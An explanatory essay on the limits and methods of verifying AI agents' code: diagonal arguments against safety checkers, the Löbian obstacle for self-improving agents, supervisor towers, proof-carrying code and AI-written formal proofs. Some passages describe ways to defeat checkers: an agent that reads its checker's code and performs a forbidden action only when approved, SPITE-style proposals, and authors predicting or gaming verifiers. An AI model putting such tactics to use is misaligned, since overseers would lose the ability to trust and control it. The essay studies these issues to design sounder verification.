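A second version of the program works even if A uses randomness or doesn't always answer. Instead of running A, it takes a program P and a text T, and checks whether T is a valid step-by-step record of A judging P to be well-behaved. If not, it stops at once. Otherwise, it runs P on the pair (P, T) and returns something different from P's answer. When A is accurate, any P with such a record stops, so the new program always stops too. But if there were a record of A approving the new program, then running the program on its own text and that record would have to return an answer different from its own answer. No such record can exist, so the probability that A approves the program is zero.

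Panigrahy and Sharan prove several variations, one of which resembles RACE. For any T, there is a program that anyone who trusts A can prove doesn't stop within T steps. The proof is short and stays the same length however large T is, but A must answer "don't know" about the program if A runs for less than about T steps.

Another variation lets the system make mistakes. If the system answers "halts" with probability p, the program it is checking only has to halt with a probability within 0.25 of p. A program built to defeat the system runs it many times on the program's own text to estimate whether p is above one half. The program loops forever if p seems to be above one half and halts otherwise. Any p above zero is then too far from the program's actual probability of halting, so the system can never answer "halts", even though the program halts with a probability of at least 99%.

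The name "human-level" makes these results sound more dramatic than they are. A system that solved every problem anyone has ever posed but abstained on GÖDEL would not count as human-level, and neither would a person. Imagine a mathematician, Ada, who never makes mistakes, and a program that reads Ada's published verdict on it and loops forever if the verdict is "well-behaved". Ada cannot publish that verdict, because doing so would make it false, but colleagues who trust Ada can prove that the program stops. Panigrahy and Sharan say that they are not arguing that human reasoning is superior, and that an accurate system could still solve a vast number of interesting cases. As with DEFY, a new system trained to recognise GÖDEL would have a Gödel program of its own.

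They also say that self-referential calls "may not be implausible" once systems have general abilities. An agent that had obtained its checker's code could try to work out the checker's verdict on it and act accordingly. The version of GÖDEL that matters for safety works like DEFY, performing BAD if A approves it and doing nothing otherwise. A recipient loses little by rejecting it, because it is safe only while A withholds approval.

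Mistakenly trusting A is the more serious danger. If A is inaccurate and approves the program, the program performs BAD, even though everyone who trusted A had a short, convincing proof that it never would.

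## Can a reasoner prove that a smarter successor is safe?

An agent that can improve itself may write a successor, a program meant to be smarter and to act in its place. The agent then has to check the program and decide whether to run it. It has no reason to suspect a trick in code it wrote, but it still can't predict everything the successor will do.

### Approving every action at once

In a 2015 paper summarised in *New report*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares argue that the agent has to use Vingean reflection, which means reasoning about its successor's actions in abstract terms. People do this too. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) give the example of somebody who plans a driving route before visiting a new city but doesn't plan each step.

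The standard model of a rational agent, which chooses the action with the highest expected utility, cannot describe an agent reasoning about a successor whose actions it can't predict. The model assumes that an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows, so an agent that knew its successor was rational would also know exactly what the successor would do. Fallenstein and Soares therefore reviewed work on agents that use formal proofs, though they doubt that real agents would rely on proofs alone.

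In this work, the parent proves that, for every action b, if the successor does b, then b is safe. Yudkowsky describes the rule as mentioning a successor's actions only inside quantifiers, which are phrases like "for every" and "there is some". The proof about PLAY, the chess program that tests each move before making it, had this form, so it held no matter how strong the search was.

PLAY is an easy case because a short program can test whether a move is legal. The parent's task is harder when no such test exists and the successor must itself determine which actions are safe.

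### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the difficulty in a 2013 paper on "tiling agents", which build successors similar to themselves, like the repeated tiles on a floor.

A formal system consists of axioms and rules of proof that a program can check. Let T be a formal system that includes basic arithmetic. The parent performs an action only after it finds a proof in T that the action is safe. The proposed successor follows the same rule with the same T, but finds proofs much faster. Write □P for "T proves P". The parent would like to argue as follows:

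1. If the successor does b, then □(b is safe). The parent can prove this from the successor's code.
2. If □(b is safe), then b is safe.
3. Therefore, if the successor does b, then b is safe.

The parent already relies on T for all its own actions, but it can't take step 2 for every action. By Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, T proves "if □P, then P" only for those P that it already proves. The parent could therefore take step 2 only for actions that T proves safe, and it would have to find those proofs itself, which was supposed to be the successor's job.

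For example, let b be the forbidden operation BAD, and suppose T proves that BAD is unsafe. If T also proved "if □(BAD is safe), then BAD is safe", it could prove that it never proves BAD safe. T would then have proved its own consistency, because an inconsistent system proves everything. Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. The parent therefore can't rule out that T contains a contradiction, which would let the successor "prove" that BAD is safe. The parent runs the same risk with its own proofs.

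### Why Löb's theorem holds

Demski and Garrabrant write the theorem in symbols as

□(□P → P) → □P.

To prove it, suppose that T proves "if □P, then P". A statement can refer to itself, much as a program like DEFY can refer to its own code. Let L be a statement equivalent to "if □L, then P".

1. If T proves L, then T can also prove □L, by checking the proof of L. From L and □L together, T proves P.
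2. T can carry out the reasoning in step 1 itself, so it proves "if □L, then □P".
3. Together with our assumption, this gives a proof in T of "if □L, then P". That statement is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
4. By step 1, T proves P. ∎

### Three generations of weaker systems

The obstacle arises because parent and successor use the same system. A parent can trust a successor that uses a weaker one. Define three systems:

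- S₀ is Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for whole numbers.
- S₁ is S₀ plus the axioms "if S₀ proves P, then P", for every statement P.
- S₂ is S₁ plus the axioms "if S₁ proves P, then P", for every statement P.

The parent uses S₂, its child uses S₁ and its grandchild uses S₀. The grandchild acts only when S₀ proves an action safe. The child's extra axioms let it infer "b is safe" from "S₀ proves that b is safe", so it can approve the grandchild. The parent's extra axioms let it make the same inference from anything S₁ proves. The parent can therefore approve the child without separately examining the child's decision to build a grandchild.

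The grandchild cannot use this method to approve a great-grandchild, because the series has no system below S₀. A parent that starts with S₁₀₀₀ gets a thousand handovers instead of two, but the number is still fixed at the start. Each generation can also prove less than the one before, even though self-improvement is meant to make successors more capable. Mathematicians can extend the series past all the finite numbers by using infinite ordinals as labels, but the handovers still run out, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

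### Using the same system forever

The tiling paper also contains a construction that lets every generation use the same system. It adds a symbol κ for a whole number that nobody has to specify. When the successor proves a statement about κ, the parent may accept the corresponding statement about κ − 1. Roughly, if the successor proves that all will go well for κ steps, the parent can count on κ − 1 steps after the handover, which is itself one step, for a total of κ. But each generation still loses some of the ability to prove things.

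Constructions that avoid this loss can run into what Demski and Garrabrant call the procrastination paradox, in which an agent trusts its future self without good reason. Suppose an agent must eventually press a button, and any day will do. Each day it reasons that tomorrow's version will make sure the button gets pressed, so it can do something else today. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way, and the button never gets pressed. Such agents tend to be consistent, but they prove some false statements.

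The paradox is a much bigger problem for rules like "eventually answer every request" than for "never perform BAD". If a program performs BAD, it does so at some step, and tracing the program up to that step gives a proof of this in T. If T also proved that the program never performs BAD, T would be inconsistent. So as long as T is consistent, every program it proves safe in this sense is safe, even if T proves false statements about other things. A designer who cares only about BAD therefore needs to trust only that T is consistent, although the parent still can't prove this within T.

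### Widening the licence

In *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, the mathematician Nik Weaver (2013) imagines a machine that is allowed to perform some action once it has proved a statement A. The machine builds an assistant that uses the same formal system and reports when it has proved A. The report shows the machine only that A is provable, which is not enough for it to act. It has to get the proof and check every line, even though it already knows the check will succeed. The same problem could arise without an assistant. The machine could find a short proof that A is provable but still be unable to act, because any actual proof of A is astronomically long.

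The obvious repair is to let "A is provable" count as a licence too. This handles both cases, but Weaver gives two others that it misses:

- The machine proves that A(n) is provable for every number n, but cannot prove "for every n, A(n)".
- The machine proves "either A is true or A is provable", but cannot prove either half.

Deleting "provable" everywhere does not work either, because it can turn a true statement into a false one. Arithmetic proves that if its own consistency is provable, then it is inconsistent. Without the word "provable", this becomes "if arithmetic is consistent, then it is inconsistent".

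Weaver instead introduces a predicate, "assertible", for statements that have a perfect justification. The axioms allow inferring "A is assertible" from A, but not the reverse. The resulting system proves that all its own theorems are assertible, whereas Löb's theorem would prevent it from proving that they are all true. If the machine is allowed to act on assertible statements, it can act on its assistant's report without rereading the proof.

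The drawback is that the machine can never infer in general that an assertible statement is true. Weaver proves that if the underlying axioms about numbers are true, the system never proves a false arithmetical statement assertible. But this reassurance comes from someone outside the system who accepts those axioms. The system also has to give up the assumption that every statement about assertibility is either true or false.

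### Changing the logic of belief

Löb's theorem is not only about proofs. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, lists four conditions under which it also applies to knowledge or belief:

- The agent can form sentences about its own knowledge or beliefs.
- It knows what follows from the things it knows.
- It knows everything that the logic proves.
- If it knows something, it knows that it knows it.

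Many standard logics of knowledge meet all but the first condition and include the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true. If the agent can also form self-referential sentences, Löb's theorem implies that it knows everything, including contradictions.

Ahrenbach proposes logics without the fourth condition, so their agents don't always know what they know or believe. This is plausible for people, but it doesn't help an agent that believes exactly what T proves, because T can always check its own proofs and so meets the fourth condition.

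Dropping the condition is also not enough, because the sentence "I do not know this sentence" still leads to a contradiction. If the agent knew the sentence, it would be true, so the agent would not know it. The agent therefore does not know it, which makes the sentence true. But this argument proves the sentence, so by the third condition the agent does know it. David Kaplan and Richard Montague published this result, the knower paradox, in 1960. It uses only the third condition and the rule that knowledge is true, and Ahrenbach's logics keep both. The logics are therefore consistent only if the agent cannot form the sentence, but they were meant for agents that can.

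### Trust based on probabilities

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for agents that reason with probabilities. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport build on this in *Understanding Trust* (2025). They say an agent trusts its later self if it would not want to modify that self given the chance. A set of properties "tiles" if the agent has no motive to change them over time.

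Their results concern updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before learning which situation it is in. Suppose that a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid the $10 on heads. An agent willing to pay gains $45 on average. Under most decision theories, however, the agent should keep its money after heads, so an agent that follows one of them would want to rewrite itself before the flip. An updateless agent would pay, so it has no need to rewrite itself.

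In the first version that Demski and colleagues study, the agent chooses its responses to all possible situations in one calculation. They assume that results depend only on the agent's outward behaviour. Every plan that involves self-modification therefore has an equally good alternative that produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

This proof is short, but it avoids the original problem, because an agent that chooses all its future actions in advance has no smarter successor to trust. In a second version, the agent chooses its response to each situation separately, and can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, and forgets the first press before making the second. Two greens pay $10, two reds pay $5 and anything else pays nothing. If the agent expects its other press to be red, it presses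 red, so it can end up with $5 instead of $10. The simplest tiling theorem for this version must assume that such failures don't happen, which Demski and colleagues call "bold and unjustifiable". They then try narrower assumptions.

Their theorems also assume that the agent knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs. A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, replaces this assumption with logical induction. This method assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, and improves those probabilities over time. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced it in 2016 and proved that it has a kind of self-trust. Roughly, if such a reasoner supposes that its future self will give a claim a probability above 90%, then on that supposition it gives the claim at least about 90% now. The follow-up uses logical induction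 to show that, under certain conditions, the advantage an agent sees in modifying itself shrinks to zero on average as it learns.

An average that shrinks to zero still permits increasingly rare mistakes, and one bad self-modification could be irreversible. The theorem needs further assumptions, for instance that the agent's choices in different situations are statistically independent or that the agent explores enough. None of these results shows that an agent is safe, because an agent with harmful goals would also have no motive to change them.

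### Why an outside checker avoids the obstacle

A recipient of disclosed code can use a stronger formal system than the agent does. If the agent acts on proofs in S₀, a recipient who uses S₁ can prove that everything the agent does is safe, just as the child approved the grandchild. "Stronger" here means having more axioms, and using a stronger system takes no special intelligence. An ordinary laptop can check proofs in systems far stronger than S₀.

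The recipient has to believe the extra axioms, which amount to the claim that S₀ proves only true statements. But anyone who lets an agent act on proofs in S₀ already relies on this, at least for statements about safety.

A recipient who uses S₁ can even approve an unlimited line of descendants. The designer can give the agent standing permission to build any successor that keeps S₀ and obeys the same rules, including this permission. Every other action, in every generation, needs a proof in S₀ that it is safe. The recipient can prove in S₁ that all these actions are safe, though none of the agents can prove it. The drawback is that no descendant may adopt stronger axioms, however clever it becomes. If the agents could choose their own axioms, a later one might adopt a system as strong as S₁, and the recipient would face the obstacle too.

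### Can a checker accept exactly the improvements?

Löb's theorem limits what an agent can prove in its own system about a successor. A separate limit applies to every automatic procedure for approving updates, whether or not it uses proofs. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) consider a checker that receives the current agent p and a proposed replacement q, and must always stop and either accept or reject q. They show that no such checker can accept exactly the replacements that are better than p.

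Their proof uses a very simple score. An agent scores 1 if it stops on input 0 and outputs 1, and otherwise it scores 0. Let p be an agent that scores 0, and let q be this program:

```
SPITE(input):
    if the checker accepts SPITE as a replacement for p: output 0
    otherwise: output 1
```

If the checker accepts SPITE, SPITE scores 0 and is not an improvement. If the checker rejects it, SPITE scores 1 and the checker has missed an improvement. The same argument works for any score that depends only on what an agent does, provided one agent can score higher than another.

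For a checker that judges single proposals, this is close to Rice's theorem, as Moser and colleagues acknowledge. Their second theorem goes further by replacing the checker with a searcher, which receives the code of a program that generates proposals. The searcher only has to return one improvement if the program generates any, and otherwise it may report that it found none.

This is impossible too. Suppose a generator proposes q first and p every time after that. The program q runs the searcher on this generator and outputs 0 if the searcher picks q and 1 otherwise. If the searcher picks q, it has picked a program that is no better than p. If it does not, it has missed the only improvement on the list.

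Hiding the checker's code makes it harder for an author to write SPITE, but a program that defeats the checker still exists. An author who can submit many proposals and see the verdicts may also learn to predict the checker without reading its code.

Like the other impossibility results, these theorems do not apply to a checker that is allowed to reject some good proposals. They also do not apply to a procedure that consults a person, because a person is not a program that the proposal could run.

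### When the score rises and the agent gets worse

Fixed limits remove the impossibility. Suppose the score counts only what an agent does within a fixed number of steps, and the searcher considers a fixed number of proposals and allows a fixed time for generating each. The searcher can then run every proposal and return the first that scores higher than p. SPITE no longer works, because it would have to run the whole search before answering, and the search includes running SPITE up to the time limit. SPITE would therefore run out of time and score 0.

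However, the searcher now guarantees improvement only in the score it can measure. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that each raise the measured score and lower the true one. In a small example, the first agent solves all ten tasks but takes slightly too long on each. Every update makes the agent fast at one task but causes it to fail another that it used to solve slowly.

| Updates accepted | Tasks solved within the time limit | Tasks solved eventually |
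|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |

The checker gets the measured score right, and nobody is trying to deceive it, but it misses the losses because they all occur after the time limit. Moser and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation periodically with a larger limit, which would reveal the losses in this example. They leave open how well this works when the author of the updates adapts to the schedule.

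### Does safety survive self-modification?

A recipient who has verified an agent may want to know whether it will still be safe after it rewrites itself. Gumbau Mezquita models self-modification as a fixed procedure Φ that takes an agent's code and returns the code of its next version, and proves that, for some procedures Φ, no algorithm can decide for every program whether Φ keeps it safe if it was safe, or unsafe if it was unsafe.

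The proof applies Rice's theorem to the question of whether Φ preserves a program's status. It assumes that if two programs compute the same function, Φ turns them into programs that also compute the same function as each other. Whether Φ preserves a program's status then depends only on what the program computes. Further conditions on Φ ensure that some programs keep their status and others do not, so Rice's theorem applies.

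The theorem does not support Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion that, even if we know a program is safe now, no algorithm can decide whether its next version will be. If that conclusion were right, only systems whose behaviour has stopped changing could have a lasting certificate. In the paper's own example, a program counts as safe if it answers every input, and Φ turns each program into a next version that answers no input except possibly 0. No next version is safe, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is always right.

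The conclusion does hold for some other procedures. Under one of them, an agent that prints the code of a program p and stops has a next version that simulates p and then performs BAD. Every such agent is safe now, but its next version performs BAD exactly when p stops, so no method can tell for all of these agents whether they will stay safe.

The recipient can avoid this difficulty by limiting how the agent may change. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an agent limited to a small, fixed set of modifications can fall outside the theorem, though it loses some capacity for self-improvement. PLAY shows that the set does not have to be small. The proof that its moves are legal holds for any search that can only return a value. If the program may replace its search with any other of this kind but must leave the rest of PLAY unchanged, every later version will also make only legal moves. The program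 can keep getting stronger and changing its play forever. A restriction of this kind is much harder to find for harms that no filter can recognise.

### Supervisors of supervisors

If a single algorithm can't verify a self-modifying agent, a second advanced AI might supervise the agent, and a third might supervise the second. Gumbau Mezquita argues that no such chain can provide an unconditional guarantee, because the last supervisor is always uncertified, however many are added. A supervisor weaker than the agent would have blind spots. One strong enough to avoid them would itself be a general, self-modifying AI, and its future behaviour would be just as hard to certify.

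A supervisor with access to an agent's code can prove statements about its behaviour on every input, even if the supervisor is less capable than the agent. The argument about blind spots doesn't cover this case, because it assumes a supervisor that only observes the agent's behaviour on a limited set of inputs.

The theorem about towers also assumes that every supervisor modifies itself. A proof assistant's kernel can stay the same for years while it checks proofs from much more capable systems. If the top supervisor is such a kernel, the tower does not need another self-modifying AI above it. People still have to trust the kernel, but verifying a small, fixed program is much easier than verifying a general AI.

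The objection is stronger against towers made entirely of AI systems that judge one another by experience. If each system keeps learning, its good record is weak evidence of how its next version will judge.

### Proofs or tests?

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a self-improving program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it finds a proof that the rewrite will increase expected utility. If its axioms are true, it never makes a change that lowers expected utility.

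Moser and colleagues show that every design of this kind misses infinitely many genuine improvements. With their simple score, q improves on p only if p scores 0, and p may score 0 because it runs forever. No method can confirm every case in which a program runs forever, so none can confirm every genuine improvement. But a search through proofs can confirm every improvement that the proof system can prove, so the provable improvements cannot include all the genuine ones. The Löbian obstacle is a further problem if the rewritten machine will also act on proofs, because the current machine may have to show that those future proofs are trustworthy.

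Recent self-improving systems mostly use tests instead of proofs. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a software-writing agent from 2025, is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but does not require proofs. It edits its own code, tries each new version on programming tasks and uses the scores to decide which versions to develop further. In The AI Scientist, an automated research system, one language model proposes ideas and runs experiments, and an automated reviewer evaluates the results.

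Tests allow such systems to make changes that nobody could prove beneficial, which is the main reason the systems make progress. But tests also allow failures that a Gödel machine's proofs would exclude. Gumbau Mezquita describes a sequence of agents tested on a growing list of inputs. Version t gets a perfect score on its test, which covers inputs 0 to t, but answers every later input incorrectly.

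## How does proof-carrying code change the checker's task?

In 1996 George Necula and Peter Lee of Carnegie Mellon University proposed proof-carrying code, in which the program's author supplies the proof. A checker that requires proof then only has to check the proof, rather than find it or wait for someone else to find it.

*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) is about operating systems. The kernel, the core of an operating system, controls the whole machine. An application can run faster if the kernel executes some of the application's code directly, but faulty or malicious code there could crash the machine or read other users' data. The designer of an operating system therefore has much the same problem as the recipient of an agent's code.

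### From a published specification to a running program

The scheme has five steps:

1. The recipient publishes a specification. It says what a program may do, what the recipient guarantees when the program starts, and which rules of proof the author may use.
2. The author writes a program and a proof that it meets the specification, and sends both.
3. A small program on the recipient's side reads the code and derives the statement that the author has to prove. If this safety statement is true, the program never breaks the specification.
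4. A proof checker tests whether the attached proof is a correct proof of exactly that statement.
5. If it is, the recipient runs the code as often as it likes, without any further checks.

The author also derives the safety statement, to know what to prove. The recipient has to derive it again because a dishonest author could attach a valid proof of something else, such as 1 + 1 = 2.

If somebody tampers with the code in transit, the safety statement will usually change and the old proof will no longer fit it. If somebody changes both the code and the proof so that they still fit each other, the new program also meets the specification. The recipient therefore doesn't need to know who sent the program. A digital signature, by contrast, shows only where a program came from, and Necula and Lee point out that an unsafe program can be signed as easily as a safe one.

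### A loop over an array

Suppose the recipient has an array A of n numbers, where n is 0 or more. Outside programs may read A[0] to A[n − 1], and reading any other position counts as BAD. An author submits this program, which adds up the numbers:

```
SUM:
    i = 0
    total = 0
    while i ≠ n:
        total = total + A[i]
        i = i + 1
    return total
```

The author also supplies an invariant, a condition that holds whenever the program reaches the top of the loop. Here the invariant is 0 ≤ i ≤ n. It serves the same purpose as the sets of situations used to settle most of the Busy Beaver machines, where each machine starts inside its set and cannot leave it.

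The recipient's program now works backwards through the loop and collects what must be true before each line:

- At the end of each round the invariant must hold again, so 0 ≤ i ≤ n.
- Before "i = i + 1", this must be true of the value that i is about to get, so 0 ≤ i + 1 ≤ n.
- Before "total = total + A[i]", the program must also be allowed to read A[i], so 0 ≤ i < n.

A round only starts if i ≠ n. If i = n, the program returns its total and nothing more can go wrong. The safety statement is therefore that, for all whole numbers i and all n ≥ 0,

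(a) 0 ≤ 0 ≤ n, and

(b) if 0 ≤ i ≤ n and i ≠ n, then 0 ≤ i < n and 0 ≤ i + 1 ≤ n.

Part (a) is the claim that the invariant holds when the program first reaches the loop, where i = 0. Part (b) is the claim that a round that starts with the invariant true reads only a permitted position and leaves the invariant true. If both parts hold, the program never performs BAD, however many rounds it runs. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) works through a similar routine in machine code that adds up the numbers in a list. The routine's safety statement splits in the same way.

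Part (a) is true because n ≥ 0. The author's proof of part (b) could look like this:

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 ≤ i | Assumption |
| 2 | i ≤ n | Assumption |
| 3 | i ≠ n | Assumption |
| 4 | i < n | Lines 2 and 3, and the rule "if a ≤ b and a ≠ b, then a < b" |
| 5 | i + 1 ≤ n | Line 4, and the rule "if a < b, then a + 1 ≤ b" |
| 6 | 0 ≤ i + 1 | Line 1, and the rule "if 0 ≤ a, then 0 ≤ a + 1" |

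The proof checker compares each line with the rule it cites. Lines 1 and 4 show that the program is allowed to read A[i], and lines 5 and 6 show that the invariant still holds afterwards. The same six lines apply whether the array holds ten numbers or ten billion.

Rules for a real processor need more care because its numbers have a fixed size. On the 64-bit machine that Necula and Lee used, adding 1 to the largest number gives 0. Under their rules, one can conclude that a + b − b = a only after proving that a fits into 64 bits.

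Suppose a hostile author changes the last line of the loop to "i = i + 2". If n is odd, i skips n and the program keeps reading past the end of the array. The recipient's program would then derive the condition 0 ≤ i + 2 ≤ n in part (b), which has no proof because it is false when i = n − 1.

The recipient doesn't have to trust the invariant either, because a bad invariant can't get an unsafe program approved, though it can get a safe one rejected. With the weaker invariant 0 ≤ i, part (b) would be false, because i could already be larger than n. With an impossible invariant such as i < i, part (a) would be false.

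Necula and Lee justify the method with an imaginary processor that checks every read and write and gets stuck if one is forbidden. They prove that a program whose safety statement has a proof never gets stuck. A real processor, which doesn't make these checks, will therefore run the program in exactly the same way.

### What the proofs cost

Necula and Lee tried the method on packet filters. A packet filter is a short routine that looks at each packet of data arriving from a network and decides whether an application wants it. Their specification let a filter read only the packet and 16 bytes of scratch memory, and write only to the scratch memory. It also allowed only forward jumps, so every filter was certain to stop. They wrote four filters by hand in the processor's own instructions:

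| What the filter accepts | Instructions | Size including proof (bytes) | Time to check (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All internet (IP) packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP and address-lookup packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The program that searched for the proofs was "admittedly a toy". When it needed no human help, it took 5 to 10 seconds per filter, thousands of times as long as checking the proof. The proof checker was about five pages of code.

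The usual method at the time, the Berkeley Packet Filter (BPF), tested each memory access while the filter ran, which made filters about ten times slower. After 1,200 packets, or a little over a second of traffic on the measured network, the TCP filter had saved as much time as its proof check took.

Loops made proofs harder to produce. Necula and Lee also certified a 39-instruction checksum routine with a loop. The routine and its proof took up 1,610 bytes, and the check took 3.6 milliseconds, but they had to write the loop invariant by hand. They considered finding invariants the main obstacle to producing proofs automatically.

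Proofs can also become very long. The safety statement has to cover both outcomes of every branch, so a long series of branches could make the proof exponentially larger than the program. Extra invariants between the branches limit this growth by dividing the proof into smaller parts. In the packet filters, the proof was about three times the size of the code. *A Proof-Carrying Code Architecture for Java* reports proofs of 10–40% of the code size for a later system.

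### Why Rice's theorem doesn't stop this

Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that can decide whether any given program is safe. A proof checker has the easier task of deciding whether a given text proves a given statement. The answer depends only on the text, and the checker can find it by going through finitely many lines. Finding the proof is still undecidable in general, as Necula and Lee acknowledge, but that task now falls to the program's author.

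The author is also in a better position to solve it. A general method has to work for every program, whereas the author has only one, knows why each line is there and can change the code. An author who can't prove that i stays within the array can insert a test that stops the program if it doesn't. The test makes the proof easy but slows the program slightly. The author has to prove that the program halts only if the specification requires it.

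However, the recipient rejects safe programs that have no proof. The Goldbach program is one of them while the conjecture remains unproved. DEFY is another, and if the proof system is sound, DEFY's author will never find a proof in it. These rejections matter little if the author can submit a different program that does the same job.

### Which programs must the checker admit?

Pérez-Acle states this trade-off as a theorem about admission. As before, the set A of programs that a checker admits must contain O, the programs it must admit, and lie within P, the safe programs. A checker that must always reach a verdict can satisfy both conditions exactly when some decidable set A contains O and lies within P. If the checker may run forever on some programs without reaching a verdict, A need only be confirmable. This holds because the programs that a working checker admits form such a set and,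 conversely, a checker can run the procedure for any such set and admit a program whenever the answer is yes.

In proof-carrying code, A is the set of programs for which a proof exists. This set is confirmable but in general not decidable. A recipient with only the code would have to search through all possible proofs and might never finish. The author must attach a proof, so the recipient only has to check that one and always reaches a verdict. The author takes on the search for a proof, which might never end.

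Some requirements on a checker are impossible to meet even though they exempt infinitely many safe programs. For example, to admit every safe program of the TRAP form, a checker would have to confirm every case in which a program runs forever, which no procedure can do. Requiring a checker to admit all the safe programs of a given type is therefore reasonable only for some types.

At the other extreme are sets so simple that a checker can test membership at a glance, such as the machines that do not contain BAD. Pérez-Acle's test of that set, which ran from 2,744 machines with three internal states to 5,153,632 with five, also covered a simple set for each of the other two rules. None of the simple sets admitted a machine that broke its rule, but two of them admitted a shrinking share of the machines that kept it:

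| Rule | Machines the set admits | Share of compliant machines admitted, three states | Share admitted, five states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never perform BAD | Those that do not contain BAD | 71.9% | 47.3% |
| Keep the secret | Those that publish nothing | 35.3% | 10.9% |
| Answer every request | Those that cannot return to an earlier state | 100% | 100% |

The losses in the top two rows come from the crudeness of the sets, not from undecidability, since a slower method can classify all these machines exactly. Proofs are one way to recover some of them. A text search has to reject the harmless "if 1 = 2" program, but the program's author could easily prove it safe, and the recipient could check that proof without a more sophisticated checker.

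### The checker in the Linux kernel

The best-known checker of this kind in everyday use is part of Linux's eBPF system, which lets people load small programs into the core of a running operating system, for example to filter network traffic or measure performance. Before loading a program, the checker follows the paths the program could take and tracks the values each variable could have. It rejects the program if it can't rule out a forbidden memory access or an endless loop. It also rejects programs that would take too long to analyse, so it always reaches a verdict, and the set of programs it admits is therefore decidable in Pérez-Acle's terms.

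An eBPF program arrives without a proof, so the checker has to do all the reasoning itself. This makes the checker much more complicated than a proof checker, and mistakes in it have let unsafe programs through. If it rejects a safe program, the author can't submit a proof of safety and has to rewrite the program until it passes.

*Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rax* (2025) proposes removing the separate check. Developers would write extensions in the safe part of the programming language Rust, whose compiler already prevents most memory errors. A small support system would enforce properties that are difficult to establish in advance, such as that the extension eventually stops.

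### An author far more capable than the checker

The five steps don't limit how capable the author can be. The proof checker's work depends on the length of the proof, not on the ingenuity needed to find it, so a very simple checker can check the work of a very capable author. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* reduces the code the recipient must trust to under 2,700 lines. An earlier proof-carrying system for Java needed 36,000 lines, and ordinary systems for running Java programs needed 50,000 to 200,000.

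Mathematics now has extreme examples of such a gap, including the Riemann hypothesis and, within days, VP ≠ VNP. Leslie Valiant proposed the latter conjecture in 1979. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent, whose formulas differ only in some plus and minus signs. The determinant can be calculated quickly, but Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no fast method that uses only additions and multiplications. According to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), for more than forty years nobody could prove that calculating the permanent of a table with m rows takes more than roughly m² log m steps.

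On November 23, 2026, Anthropic released a proof by its model Claude that VP ≠ VNP. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) describes a 70-page paper with a Lean version of 324 files and roughly 73,000 lines. OpenAI released its own proof less than four hours later, with 440,000 lines of Lean. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that the Cambridge researcher Tom Gur said the advance went far beyond mathematicians' existing techniques.

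Lean had checked every step of Anthropic's proof before any mathematician had worked through all of it. People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they mean, but for that they only need to read the definitions and the theorem, not all 73,000 lines.

Mathematicians may find a proof unsatisfying if they can check it but not follow it, because they want to understand why a theorem is true. In September 2026 Claude wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* concluded that the constraint had shifted "from writing proofs to reading them". A recipient deciding whether to run a program doesn't have this problem, because they have to understand the specification but only need to know that the proof is correct.

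### Can AI systems write software with proofs?

Proof-carrying code needs proofs about programs, which AI systems were weak at writing until recently. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested the models of the time on "vericoding", in which a model receives a formal specification and has to write both a program and a proof that the program meets it. The benchmark has 12,504 specifications in three systems. The models succeeded on 27% of the tasks in Lean, 44% in Verus (a proof tool for Rust) and 82% in Dafny (a language that uses an automatic solver to fill in routine steps).

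By late 2026, the best models could prove far more programs correct. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in October, Claude Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325 theorems that state the correctness of 1,007 Rust programs for solving programming-contest problems. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. In May, GPT-5.5, the best model that VeriContest's creators had tested, had found an accepted proof for 13.95% of the benchmark's problems on its first attempt.

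The two results aren't directly comparable. GPT-5.5 used Verus and had one attempt per problem, while Opus 5.5 used Lean and could submit a proof up to 40 times. But 71% of Opus 5.5's proofs passed at the first official check, and several cheaper models did nearly as well on a small sample.

Opus 5.5 also found the invariants, which Necula and Lee had to find by hand. One of the programs reverses the digits of a number by moving them one at a time from the old number to the new one. The model's invariant is that neither number is ever negative and that moving the remaining digits would give the right answer.

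Serbanuta and colleagues let the model write only the proof. Their system checked that the theorem and the translated program matched the originals byte for byte, and rejected any proof that used an axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones. A recipient would need the same precautions against an untrusted author, who could otherwise weaken the theorem or assume it without proof.

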